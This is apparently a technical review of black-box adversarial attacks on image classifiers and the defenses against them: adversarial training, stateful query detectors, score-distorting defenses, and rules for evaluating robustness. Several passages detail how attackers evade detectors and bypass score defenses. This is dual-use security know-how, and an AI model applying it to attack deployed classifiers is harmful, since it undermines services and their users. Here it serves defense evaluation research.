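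If the decision boundary is farther than ε from an image in every direction, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the classification, so all three attacks fail. This applies to transferred examples whether the substitute model learned from the original labels or from the target's. A boundary attack can still find the boundary, but only with a perturbation larger than ε.

The formula guarantees robustness only for images on which the inner maximum is small, and running PGD does not prove that the maximum has been found. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But training did not make the worst loss small for every image. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under their strongest white-box attack and 64%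 accurate under transfer attacks.

### Examples from other networks

Earlier researchers trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step to save computation on ImageNet. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that this can leave a network vulnerable, because it can reach a low training loss without learning to resist strong perturbations. Its loss surface can instead become so sharply curved near each image that a single gradient step produces only weak ones.

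An adversarially trained Inception-v3 network misclassified 26.6% of the examples made from its own gradient, but about 36% of those made on other networks. This is a case of gradient masking. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the gradient step, the white-box error rate rose to 64.8%.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also uses examples made on other, already trained networks. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the highest error rate under a set of transfer attacks was 44.4% without a defense, 34.5% with single-step training and 27.0% with the ensemble method. The error rate on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%.

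The network won the first round of a 2017 defense competition with 70 entries. The second-placed team in the final round used the same network, but applied Xie's random resizing and padding to the images first. The barrier-zone study instead tests Xie's defense on an ordinary network. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack cut the network's accuracy to 22%, and that training with multi-step attacks had superseded their method.

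The paper considers only transfer attacks, and its theory covers only future attackers who are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. Training on other networks' adversarial examples moves the boundary away in the directions those examples take, but it may leave the boundary close in other directions, where a boundary attack can find it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST

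Mahmood and colleagues tested both kinds of training, using "Madry" for the multi-step kind. These are the robust accuracies against the strongest untargeted attack of each type:

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Pure | Mixed | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.8% | 38.4% | 25.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Madry | 75.2% | 53.4% | 76.7% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 85.2% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 0% |
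| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 93.6% | 35.1% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Madry | 80.6% | 65.5% | 48.9% | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ensemble | 93.6% | 53.8% | 34.4% | 0% |

Ensemble training helps against substitute attacks but not against boundary attacks. Madry-style training helps against all three attack types, but it lowers clean accuracy by 17.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on Fashion-MNIST. Under the strongest attack against it on CIFAR-10, the Madry-trained model classifies 39% of all test images correctly. This is the best result in the study for a target with fixed answers, compared with about 30% for BARZ-8.

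The 96% on Fashion-MNIST overstates the network's robustness. The mixed attack fooled the same network on 51.1% of images with the same ε, so adversarial examples exist within the budget for about half of the images, and both boundary attacks missed most of them. The mixed attack's successful examples came from FGSM, which makes the same kind of full-budget changes that RayS searches among.

### Why the mixed attack looks weaker than the pure one

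The mixed attack appears much weaker than the pure attack against Madry-style training on CIFAR-10, even though the mixed attacker has more information. On Fashion-MNIST, the mixed attack is stronger, as expected. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain the reversal on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results suggest that most of it comes from how they counted.

C&W's minimal changes seldom transfer, so a target with fixed answers should still get nearly every image right if it classified the image correctly before the attack. That is what happens in the mixed attack. In the pure attack, the figures stay just below clean accuracy instead, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

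| Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, pure with C&W | Robust accuracy, mixed with C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.8% | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| One secret transformation (Guo) | 90.9% | 90.4% | 99.2% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.2% | 84.9% | 98.5% |
| Xie | 70.6% | 69.4% | 83.7% |
| Barrage of Random Transforms, ten | 48.7% | 46.6% | 58.1% |

This pattern would arise if the pure tests included images that the target already misclassified. Mahmood and colleagues write that they attacked only correctly classified images, but the pure results fit that description poorly. Dividing each pure figure by clean accuracy gives an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, if the target always returns a label. For the Madry-style networks, the limits are:

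| Method | CIFAR-10, pure (at most) | CIFAR-10, mixed | Fashion-MNIST, pure (at most) | Fashion-MNIST, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73.1% | 77.7% | 81.3% | 48.9% |
| BIM | 80.0% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| MIM | 71.0% | 76.7% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| PGD | 79.7% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the strongest attacks shrinks from 23 points to about 6. On Fashion-MNIST, the two attacks perform almost equally except with FGSM, where the mixed attack is far stronger. FGSM has no comparable lead over the other methods against any other defense in the study, so that run is worth repeating.

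The published figures are not enough to explain the remaining 6 points. One possible cause is chance in training the substitute, and training several substitutes with different random starts would show how much the results vary. Another is the target's labels, since a Madry-style network mislabels about a quarter of clean test images and a small substitute may learn its unusual boundary badly. The same two-substitute comparison as for Xie's defense would test this second cause.

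The correction would also raise the pure-attack robust accuracy reported in earlier sections, from 35.2% to at most 50% for Xie's defense and from 36.0% to at most 41% for the four-network Mul-Def. The pure attack would still fool both defenses on at least half of the images. But switching to the mixed attack would then lower the robust accuracy of Xie's defense by up to 24 points, compared with about 15 for the undefended network, so the mixed attack may adapt to that defense's randomness after all. For defenses that can refuse to answer, the correction could raise or lower the figures, because the study counts a refusal as a success even on an image the defense could not classify in the first place.

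### Larger networks

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers in *RobustBlack*. Nine transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model, two only query the target, and two (BASES and TREMBA) combine substitutes with queries. The abstract counts eight defenses, but the detailed results cover nine defended models, all of which use some form of adversarial training. The perturbation budget was ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), less than a third of the barrier-zone study's budget for CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if it changed the label the target gave the clean image, so the target's existing errors did not count as successes.

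The table shows success rates against an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters that had the highest robust accuracy of the nine in a public ranking. It also includes AutoAttack, the white-box test suite, for comparison.

| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
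| Momentum | substitute | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| LGV | many versions of one substitute | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | substitutes and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | substitutes and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | hard labels | under 40% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square | scores | over 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | parameters | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Even the simpler adversarially trained network stops nearly all the transfer attacks. But the white-box attack succeeds on 43.8% of images, so adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget for many images on which the black-box attacks fail. The low black-box success rates are therefore better evidence of the limits of current attacks than of where the decision boundary lies.

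Djilani and colleagues tested only one boundary attack, SignFlip. They gave it just 1,000 queries per image, and it was among the two weakest attacks on the ordinary network. They did not run HopSkipJump, RayS or a mixed attack, so their results provide little evidence about the kind of attack that did the most damage to Madry-style training on CIFAR-10.

The small budget explains only part of the resistance to transfer. At ε = 16/255, slightly above the CIFAR-10 budget, momentum examples fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 10.5% of images and Swin-L on 3.4%. TREMBA fooled them on 32.7% and 16.4%. Momentum examples had a much higher success rate, 40.6%, in Wang and colleagues' benchmark at the same budget, partly because that rate includes errors their adversarially trained network would have made without an attack.

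Network size alone seems to matter little. Among three networks with the same standard adversarial training, momentum examples fooled both the smallest and the largest on 1.3% of images. The models that did best combined adversarial training with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. Djilani and colleagues argue that such methods now make large networks robust without lowering their clean accuracy, but they give no clean accuracies for the models they tested, so their results neither support nor contradict this.

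One model mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one to preserve accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.5% of images, slightly fewer than against Swin-L. But BASES succeeded on 4.8%, nearly four times its rate against Swin-L, probably because its substitute models resembled the ordinary network.

### Robust substitutes

The attacks above used ordinary substitutes. Djilani and colleagues repeated them with adversarially trained ones, again at ε = 4/255:

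| Target | Momentum, ordinary substitute | Momentum, robust substitute | BASES, ordinary substitutes | BASES, robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Across all attacks, robust substitutes raised success against robust targets by about 6.5 points on average and lowered it against the ordinary target by 35 points. The gradients of robust networks also pointed in more similar directions, even when their architectures differed.

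LGV retrains its substitute at a high learning rate to collect many versions of it, which reduced the robust substitute's robust accuracy to 0%. LGV then improved only from 1.1% to 1.6% against Swin-L, so the advantage seems to come from the substitute's robustness rather than its architecture. The BASES result against Swin-L is harder to interpret because one of its robust substitutes was Swin-B, a smaller model that the same researchers trained with the same methods.

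Both substitute attacks in the barrier-zone study used an ordinary small network, so their figures for Madry-style training probably overstate its strength. A pure attacker with the full training set could adversarially train a substitute without querying the target. An attacker who does not know how the defender trained the target could try to make examples that fool both an ordinary and a robust substitute. A mixed attacker can submit a few examples from each kind of substitute and see which work better. Copying the target's labels does not replace adversarial training, because a substitute can agree with a robust network on the training images and still have a decision boundary close to those images.

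## Monitoring queries and altering scores

The defenses described so far change how the target labels images. A service can also leave its classifier unchanged and either look for attacks among the queries it receives or distort the scores it returns.

### How stateful detection works

A stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and handles each new image in three steps:

1. Compute a fingerprint, a code that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly.
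2. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries.
3. If too much of it matches, treat the query as part of an attack. The service can then refuse to answer, ban the account or repeat an earlier answer.

Blacklight, a detector from 2022, rounds pixel values coarsely and cuts the image into short windows, which together form a fingerprint of the image. For an eight-pixel image, it might round brightness values of 0–79 to 0, 80–159 to 1, 160–239 to 2 and higher values to 3, then cut the image into four windows of two pixels each. It would flag a query if at least three of its four windows matched those of an earlier query.

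| Query | Pixel values | Windows | Matches | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 30 95, 140 200, 210 60, 20 30 | 01, 12, 20, 00 | – | no |
| Copy with every value shifted by 5 | 35 90, 145 195, 205 65, 25 25 | 01, 12, 20, 00 | 4 | yes |
| Unrelated photograph | 180 170, 90 40, 30 100, 220 130 | 22, 10, 01, 21 | 1 | no |
| Next frame from the same camera | 30 95, 140 200, 210 60, 170 185 | 01, 12, 20, 22 | 3 | yes |

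The last row shows a false alarm, because a fixed camera also produces many similar images. Raising the threshold to four matches would prevent it, but an attacker could then evade detection by changing a single window.

### What each attack's queries look like

Boundary attacks are the easiest to detect. HopSkipJump submits at least 100 almost identical copies of one image in every round.

A pure attacker submits one finished image per attempt and never submits the original, so the detector has nothing to match it with. The detector can only detect an attacker who repeatedly submits versions of the same image.

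The mixed attack falls in between. Its first 50,000 queries are different training images, which look like ordinary use apart from their number. It then sends shifted copies, so the target receives either 5 or 16 versions of each image in total, depending on which account of the algorithm is right. These versions also differ from each other more than HopSkipJump's do. A shift of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, so with levels 80 steps wide it moves roughly a third of the pixel values to a new level. A window matches only if none of its values changes level, so a detector like Blacklight would probably miss many of the copies.

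A detector that recognized every copy would still stop only part of the mixed attack. AdvQDet, a recent system, answers a suspicious query with the label it gave to the most similar earlier image. The attacker would then have the target's labels for all 50,000 originals and the same labels again for the copies. A pure attacker can already make such a training set using the original labels, so the detector might reduce the mixed attack to about the strength of a pure one. It would not stop the finished adversarial examples, because each is a single new image.

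In principle, stateful detection can catch boundary attacks, may catch part of a mixed attack, and cannot catch a pure attack that succeeds on the first attempt. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write that the robustness of these detectors to transfer attacks "has not yet been systematically evaluated". Their tests don't include queries used to train a substitute model, nor do the tests of the improved detector described next. Research on model extraction (copying a model by using its answers) has produced separate detectors for these queries, such as PRADA (2019).

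### An improved detector

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* adds a second check to reduce false alarms. The first phase resembles Blacklight but uses coarser levels and secret random rounding. For an ImageNet image, it samples 75 windows of 50 values each and flags the query if more than 7 match. It then groups flagged queries by image similarity and passes any group that reaches 15 members to the second phase.

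The second phase follows one score through the group, that of the class predicted for the first image. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so this score tends to drift, while for harmless similar images it should only jitter. The detector measures drift with the Ljung–Box test. If r is the correlation between each score and the next, the simplest version of the test computes

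Q = n(n + 2) · r² / (n − 1)

for n scores. When 15 scores fall steadily, r is 0.8 and Q is 11.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With random jitter and an r of 0.2, Q is only 0.7, which is unremarkable. The detector raises an alarm when the probability of a chance result is below 2.5%. The defender can run this check even if the service returns only hard labels, because the scores are still available internally.

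The main test hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. These are the ImageNet results for the two best-known boundary attacks:

| Detector | Random walk, caught | False alarms | HopSkipJump, caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 83% | 49% | 98% | 37% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 42% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| New detector | 98% | 9% | 100% | 4% |

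On CIFAR-10, the new detector caught every attack query without a false alarm. The 4% to 9% false-alarm rate on camera stills would be far too high for a service that bans accounts automatically, although few services receive so many stills. The test also shuffled the stills, which removes any gradual trend that real footage might have. In a separate test, the detector raised no alarm on any of 100 sequences of successive frames.

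On average, the detector identifies an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. HopSkipJump would not yet have finished its first direction estimate, but a faster boundary attack such as DPAttack could often succeed before it is detected.

The paper also tests OARS, an attack that probes a detector to learn how much it must randomly change its queries to avoid detection. With 50,000 queries per image, OARS never succeeded against the new detector. On ImageNet, OARS succeeded against Blacklight on 35% of images when combined with HopSkipJump and on 55% with the random walk. These rates come from only 20 images, and the test covers only the first phase. An attacker who also tried to hide the drift in the scores might do better.

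### Three detectors that claimed complete robustness

The papers on three other recent detectors, GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, had reported that OARS never succeeded against them. Ali and colleagues tested all three detectors with Square, a score-based attack that alters random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified.

GWAD examines how each query differs from the one before. The original tests used only limits on the Euclidean size of the change to the image. Under a per-pixel limit of 0.05, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on over 99% of CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. QPA links similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones. A modified Square attack beat it on 59.5% of ImageNet images at the same per-pixel limit.

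AdvQDet was the strongest detector. It uses a neural network trained to give an image and its altered copies similar fingerprints, and it usually detects an attack by the third query. Against it, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on only 4.5% of images, always with its first query, and no detector of this kind can prevent a first-query success.

Ali and colleagues then designed an attack that makes its queries look less alike. They also let it start again repeatedly, on the assumption that a detector with limited memory must sometimes clear its records. QPA, for example, does so every 24 hours. The table gives success rates on 200 ImageNet images, including a version of the defense that randomly crops and resizes each query:

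| Budget ε | Restarts | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09 | 21 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

These attacks used scores, and Ali and colleagues leave a hard-label version to future work. A boundary attacker usually needs more queries and would have to hide all of them, so the success rates probably overstate the danger from hard-label attacks. But those rates still refute the claims of complete robustness.

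Random cropping helps AdvQDet partly because it often removes the part of the query that disguises it. Detection and randomness should also help each other against boundary attacks. To overcome random labels, an attacker has to submit the same image repeatedly or use more shifted copies, and a stateful detector looks for such queries.

AdvQDet also raises many false alarms when different classes look alike. On German traffic signs, even the stricter of two similarity thresholds produced false alarms for 73% of "speed limit 80" signs, compared with 0.5% of stop signs, all from matches with signs of another class. AdvQDet gives a flagged image the label of the earlier image it matched, so a driver-assistance system could receive the wrong speed limit even when no one is attacking it.

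### Bending the scores

A score-based attacker usually tries to shrink the margin between the top class and the runner-up until the label changes. Several defenses falsify this margin in the scores they return but keep the top label.

An early score-altering defense, AAA, makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls. An attacker can respond by accepting changes that appear to raise the margin. In tests reported in *Dashed Line Defense*, this tactic reduced the accuracy of a network protected by AAA from 73.4% to 22.2%. A second version of AAA makes the reported margin alternately rise and fall, but an attacker can get around it by changing direction whenever progress stops. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, found that this tactic raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

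Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into short pieces so that neither direction is reliable. Let L be the true margin in raw class scores, b the largest multiple of τ that does not exceed L, and r = L − b. The defense reports one of two values:

high = b + hτ + (1 − h) · r

low = b + hτ − h · r

The high value falls as the attacker makes progress, while the low value rises. The defense switches between them in narrow bands. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the bands are 0.12 wide, and a margin below 6 becomes either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L. An ordinary attacker, who accepts a candidate only if the reported margin falls, might proceed as follows:

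| Candidate | True margin | Value | Reported margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | high | 5.23 | start |
| 2 | 4.5 | low | 0.45 | accept |
| 3 | 4.0 | low | 0.60 | reject |
| 4 | 2.0 | high | 3.20 | reject |
| 5 | 1.0 | high | 2.50 | reject |

Candidates 3 to 5 are closer to a wrong label than candidate 2, but the attacker rejects them. The only real improvement the attacker would now accept is an image that changes the label.

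The paper proves that, for a randomized version of the defense, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋, where p is the chance of the high value and e is the most that one step can change the margin. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.5, this limit is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. But in the experiments, the Square attack beat this version on about 30% of images. The proof assumes small steps and a starting margin of at least τ, and many real attacks evidently don't meet these conditions.

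The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. They tested four variants of the Square attack, with these accuracies for a WideResNet-50:

| Attacker's tactic | No defense | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| Accept worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 64.8% |
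| Accept worse candidates less and less often | 58.1% | 60.9% |

The defense works well against the standard attack. The last tactic is the strongest against the defense, but it is very weak against the undefended network, and the defense changes the tactic's result by less than 3 points. The 60.9% figure therefore partly reflects an inefficient attack, and an attack that ignored the false margins without wasting so many queries could do much better.

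### Random scaling and gradient confusion

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all raw class scores by the same random positive number m at each query. This keeps their order but changes the ratio between any two final scores from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)^m. If the top class leads by 2 to 1, m = 0.5 reduces the lead to 1.4 to 1, and m = 10 raises it to 1,024 to 1. In the strongest version, m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, so 99% of draws exceed 10. One class therefore gets nearly the whole score in most answers, and the attacker learns little more than from a hard label.

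On a CIFAR-10 network, this version cut the Square attack's success rate from 100% to 43%. The rate rose to about 76% when the attacker averaged 25 answers for each image. The scaling also made the scores less useful to honest users, because the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

The defense in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the network's own gradient to choose scores that point the attacker in a misleading direction. Averaging does not remove this distortion, because the same image always gets the same scores. If the misleading direction is at an angle θ to the true gradient, a random search with very small steps makes the wrong decision with probability θ/180°. At 50°, a typical angle in the ImageNet examples, 28% of decisions are wrong.

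On CIFAR-10, gradient confusion reduced the Square attack's success rate to 30.7% within 1,000 queries, compared with 47.3% for random scaling. For an ImageNet transformer, the paper reports a worst-case attack success rate of 30.1% under two adaptive attacks, but 33.8% under the ordinary Square attack. The defense adds about 15% to computing time.

### Why hard-label attacks are unaffected

All three defenses return the same top label as the undefended classifier for every image. Suppose an attacker runs HopSkipJump or RayS twice with the same random choices, once against the undefended classifier and once against the defended one. The first query is the same in both runs and gets the same label, so the attacker makes the same second query, and so on. Both runs therefore produce the same final image after the same number of queries.

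The same argument applies to the mixed attack, because identical labels produce an identical substitute model. The pure attack does not use the classifier's answers, and its finished examples get the same labels as before. Adding any of these defenses to the undefended networks in the barrier-zone study would therefore not change their results.

None of the three papers tests a hard-label (decision-based) attack. *Dashed Line Defense* states that its method "neither helps nor harms defense" in this setting, and Dashtbani and colleagues say that theirs is not effective against such attacks. They argue that these attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based ones need dozens. Newer boundary attacks such as DPAttack have narrowed that gap.

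An attacker who receives false scores can ignore them, so the 60.9% accuracy with Dashed Line Defense doesn't show how well a network would resist an attacker who can choose the method. A service whose users don't need scores can return only labels instead of altering the scores.

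## Testing a defense against all three attacks

Someone who tested the four-network Mul-Def with boundary attacks alone would report a robust accuracy of 70% on CIFAR-10. The pure attack lowers it to 36%. A test that avoids this mistake has five steps:

1. State what the attacker knows, what they can submit and how far they may change an image.
2. Run a pure, a mixed and a boundary attack, each at full strength.
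3. Adapt each attack to the defense.
4. Check that the attacks succeed where they ought to.
5. Report the lowest robust accuracy, next to clean accuracy.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a much longer checklist, mainly for white-box tests. The paper warns against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses fail a few.

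### What the attacker has

The first step is to make the claim specific enough for one experiment to refute, such as "at least 80% robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 against an attacker with the training set and a million hard labels". "Robust to black-box attacks" is too vague to test because it leaves out the accuracy, the perturbation size, and the attacker's data and query budget.

Carlini and colleagues tell testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even in a black-box setting. The defender may keep a small secret, as cryptographers keep a key, if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it. A new random choice for each query meets both conditions. BARZ's secret transformations may not meet either one, because replacing them means retraining every network, and Mahmood and colleagues did not test how much an attacker could learn about them from the defense's outputs.

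### Full strength

New attacks often look good because their inventors compare them with weak alternatives, and weak attacks make defenses look good too. Suya and colleagues reran a published comparison between two score-based attacks, ODS-RGF, which used four substitute models, and the Square attack, which used none. They then added the same substitutes to the Square attack in a very simple way, by first trying examples made on the substitutes and searching with queries only when those failed.

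| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square, after trying substitutes | 100% | 117 |

A tester can also strengthen the mixed attack by first submitting the substitute model's adversarial examples, then running a boundary search on the images for which those examples failed.

An attack can also be weak because it stopped too early. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks on a DenseNet-201 for longer than the usual 40 iterations, the success rate of one of them, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. Success on the substitute doesn't show when to stop, because the examples fooled it every time almost from the start, long before success on the target stopped rising. On an adversarially trained target, success instead peaked after about ten iterations. Suya and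 colleagues recommend running an attack until its success levels off. A tester can query the target freely to see when that happens, but a real pure attacker has to guess.

An attack that uses more information isn't always stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to services that return only the top score, and it mostly did worse than SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores scores. So anyone testing a service that returns scores should run hard-label attacks as well.

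Testing a defense against more attacks helps only if the attacks differ. The 14 attacks in the barrier-zone study represent far fewer than 14 distinct ideas. For example, the study counts BIM and PGD separately under both the pure and the mixed attack, although Carlini and colleagues call the two nearly identical.

Testing at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that the ranking of two defenses under the same attack can reverse when the budget or the number of iterations changes. The barrier-zone study uses one ε per dataset, so it can't show whether its rankings would hold at another. Plotting attack success against ε would show this, and for boundary attacks a second curve should plot success against the number of queries.

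### Adapting the attacks

Many defenses failed once someone designed an attack for them. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attackers evaded ten detection methods in one early study, seven of nine defenses at a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and a 2020 study broke thirteen more.

In that last study, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the researchers read each defense's paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable, studied its source code, and wrote a loss function that gradient descent could optimize. They used what they learned from each attempt to improve the next.

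For black-box attacks on the defenses in the barrier-zone study, the obvious adaptations are:

| Defense | Pure and mixed attacks | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformation of the image | average gradients over similar transformations | larger shifts and more copies |
| Random choice of network | attack several substitutes at once | repeat each query |
| Several networks that must agree | attack one substitute per input size | start from a clean image of another class |
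| Confidence threshold | push the substitute's wrong score as high as possible | start from a clean image of another class |
| Adversarial training | use an adversarially trained substitute | more queries and several starting points |

Mahmood and colleagues give a reason to run the same attacks on every defense instead, which is that results from very different attacks are hard to compare. In the 2020 study, breaking The Odds are Odd required a custom objective, while breaking Ensemble Diversity needed only more iterations of an ordinary attack. But a fixed attack can also suit one defense better than another. HopSkipJump is suited to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input and fails on randomized ones, so its results partly measure that mismatch. Reporting results from both the common and the adapted attacks would keep the defenses comparable and still show weaknesses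 that the common attacks miss.

### Extra rules for random answers

Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that gradient-free attacks failed most often because the model was randomized. A boundary test of a randomized defense should therefore either repeat each query and take a majority vote or use an attack that adjusts for noise, such as PopSkipJump.

The test also needs a rule for what counts as success. Suppose a randomized target mislabels a certain image on 10% of its draws, whatever the attacker does. An attacker who tries 20 slightly different versions, once each, has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one wrong label. Counting a single wrong label as a success would make the attack look far stronger than it is. But an attack that stops at the first wrong label is too weak, because the version it chooses still fools the target only 10% of the time.

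In *AutoAttackFix*, Yiming Liu, Kezhao Liu and colleagues (2025) corrected AutoAttack's second error, which was to judge each example on a single evaluation. Their version evaluates each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that the target misclassifies most often. This raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points against defenses that clean images with a diffusion model. The final score should come from new evaluations, because the chosen example probably did best on the first 20 partly by chance.

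Averaging over fresh draws gives the chance that one submission succeeds. If the service allows retries, the attacker may need only one success in many. An example that fools only one of Mul-Def's four networks succeeds on 25% of submissions, but has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If the defender had picked one network and kept it, retries would not improve the attacker's chances. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that a randomized defense can be less secure when deployed than its deterministic counterpart, and that designers of white-box defenses should avoid randomness where possible. For a service that allows retries, a test should report the chance of success within a stated number of submissions as well as the average.

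Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random choice and running the attack again. If HopSkipJump fooled each of Mul-Def's networks separately but not the random mixture, its failure on the mixture would be weak evidence about where the decision boundaries lie.

### Checking the attack

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attack itself is flawed. On CIFAR-10, confidence thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 both score 100% under RayS and 0% under HopSkipJump. Without the HopSkipJump run, a threshold on an ordinary network would have looked like a perfect defense against boundary attacks.

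Raising the budget can expose a failed search even when only one attack is tested. At ε = 1, the attacker may replace the whole image with a photograph of something else, so some change always succeeds if the target can recognize at least two classes. An attack that still fails at that budget is not searching properly. This test would be useful for BARZ-8's results on Fashion-MNIST (100% under RayS and 89% under HopSkipJump), because the attacks may never have found a starting point.

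Another warning sign is a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) found this with k-Winner-Take-All, the defense that builds discontinuous jumps into the network. Its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. More than 10 points of that drop came from the Square attack, AutoAttack's only black-box method, which ran after the gradient-based methods had finished. Running Square with 30 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy to 7.4%.

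Some checks for white-box attacks don't carry over directly to transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues expect iterated attacks to beat single-step ones, but an iterated attack can overfit the substitute model and transfer worse to the target. In a transfer test, the check applies to success on the substitute, where the iterated attack should succeed more often.

Testers also need working copies of the defense. Researchers who examined the 2018 conference defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask defense designers to publish their code, trained models and attack settings. The barrier-zone study is incomplete here because its appendix lacks the promised explanation of HopSkipJump's query budget.

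### Why the lowest result counts

An attacker chooses the attack that works, so robust accuracy averaged over attacks means little. The undefended CIFAR-10 network averages 49% over the study's 14 untargeted attacks because C&W and EAD hardly ever succeed, but its lowest accuracy against any single attack is 0%. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, drew criticism for reporting such averages.

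Even the lowest result can be too high. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50. Each leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who tries both fools 50 images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a count per image:

robust accuracy = share of images on which every attack fails

AutoAttack works this way, running each of its four methods only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The barrier-zone study gives only a total for each attack, which sets limits on robust accuracy against all three. Against the four-network Mul-Def, the strongest pure, mixed and boundary attacks succeed on 64.0%, 62.7% and 30% of images. Robust accuracy is 36% if these successes overlap as much as possible and 0% if they overlap as little as possible. For BARZ-8R6, it is between 63% and 86.5%.

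The count assumes the attacker can try more than one image. A pure attacker with a single attempt has to choose an attack in advance, so the lowest average is the right figure for that attacker.

### Two ways to score a defense

Mahmood and colleagues combine clean and robust accuracy in one number:

δ = p − p_d · (1 − α)

Here p is the clean accuracy of the undefended network, p_d is that of the defended network, and α is the attack success rate. The product p_d · (1 − α) is the share of test images that the defended network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. δ is therefore the total drop in accuracy from the undefended network without an attack to the defended network under attack, and a smaller δ is better.

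For the four-network Mul-Def on CIFAR-10, p is 0.928 and p_d is 0.871. RayS, the stronger boundary attack, has an α of 0.30, which gives

δ = 0.928 − 0.871 × 0.70 = 0.318

The pure attack's α of 0.64 gives 0.928 − 0.871 × 0.36 = 0.614. Adding the substitute attacks to the test almost doubles the measured loss.

*Beware the Black-Box* instead uses the gain over no defense,

A = D − V

where D and V are the robust accuracies of the defended and the undefended network under the same attack. The two measures give very different pictures of Mul-Def:

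| Attack | V | D | A (points) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 38.4% | 36.0% | −2.4 | 0.614 |
| Mixed | 25.9% | 37.3% | +11.4 | 0.603 |
| Boundary | 0% | 70% | +70 | 0.318 |
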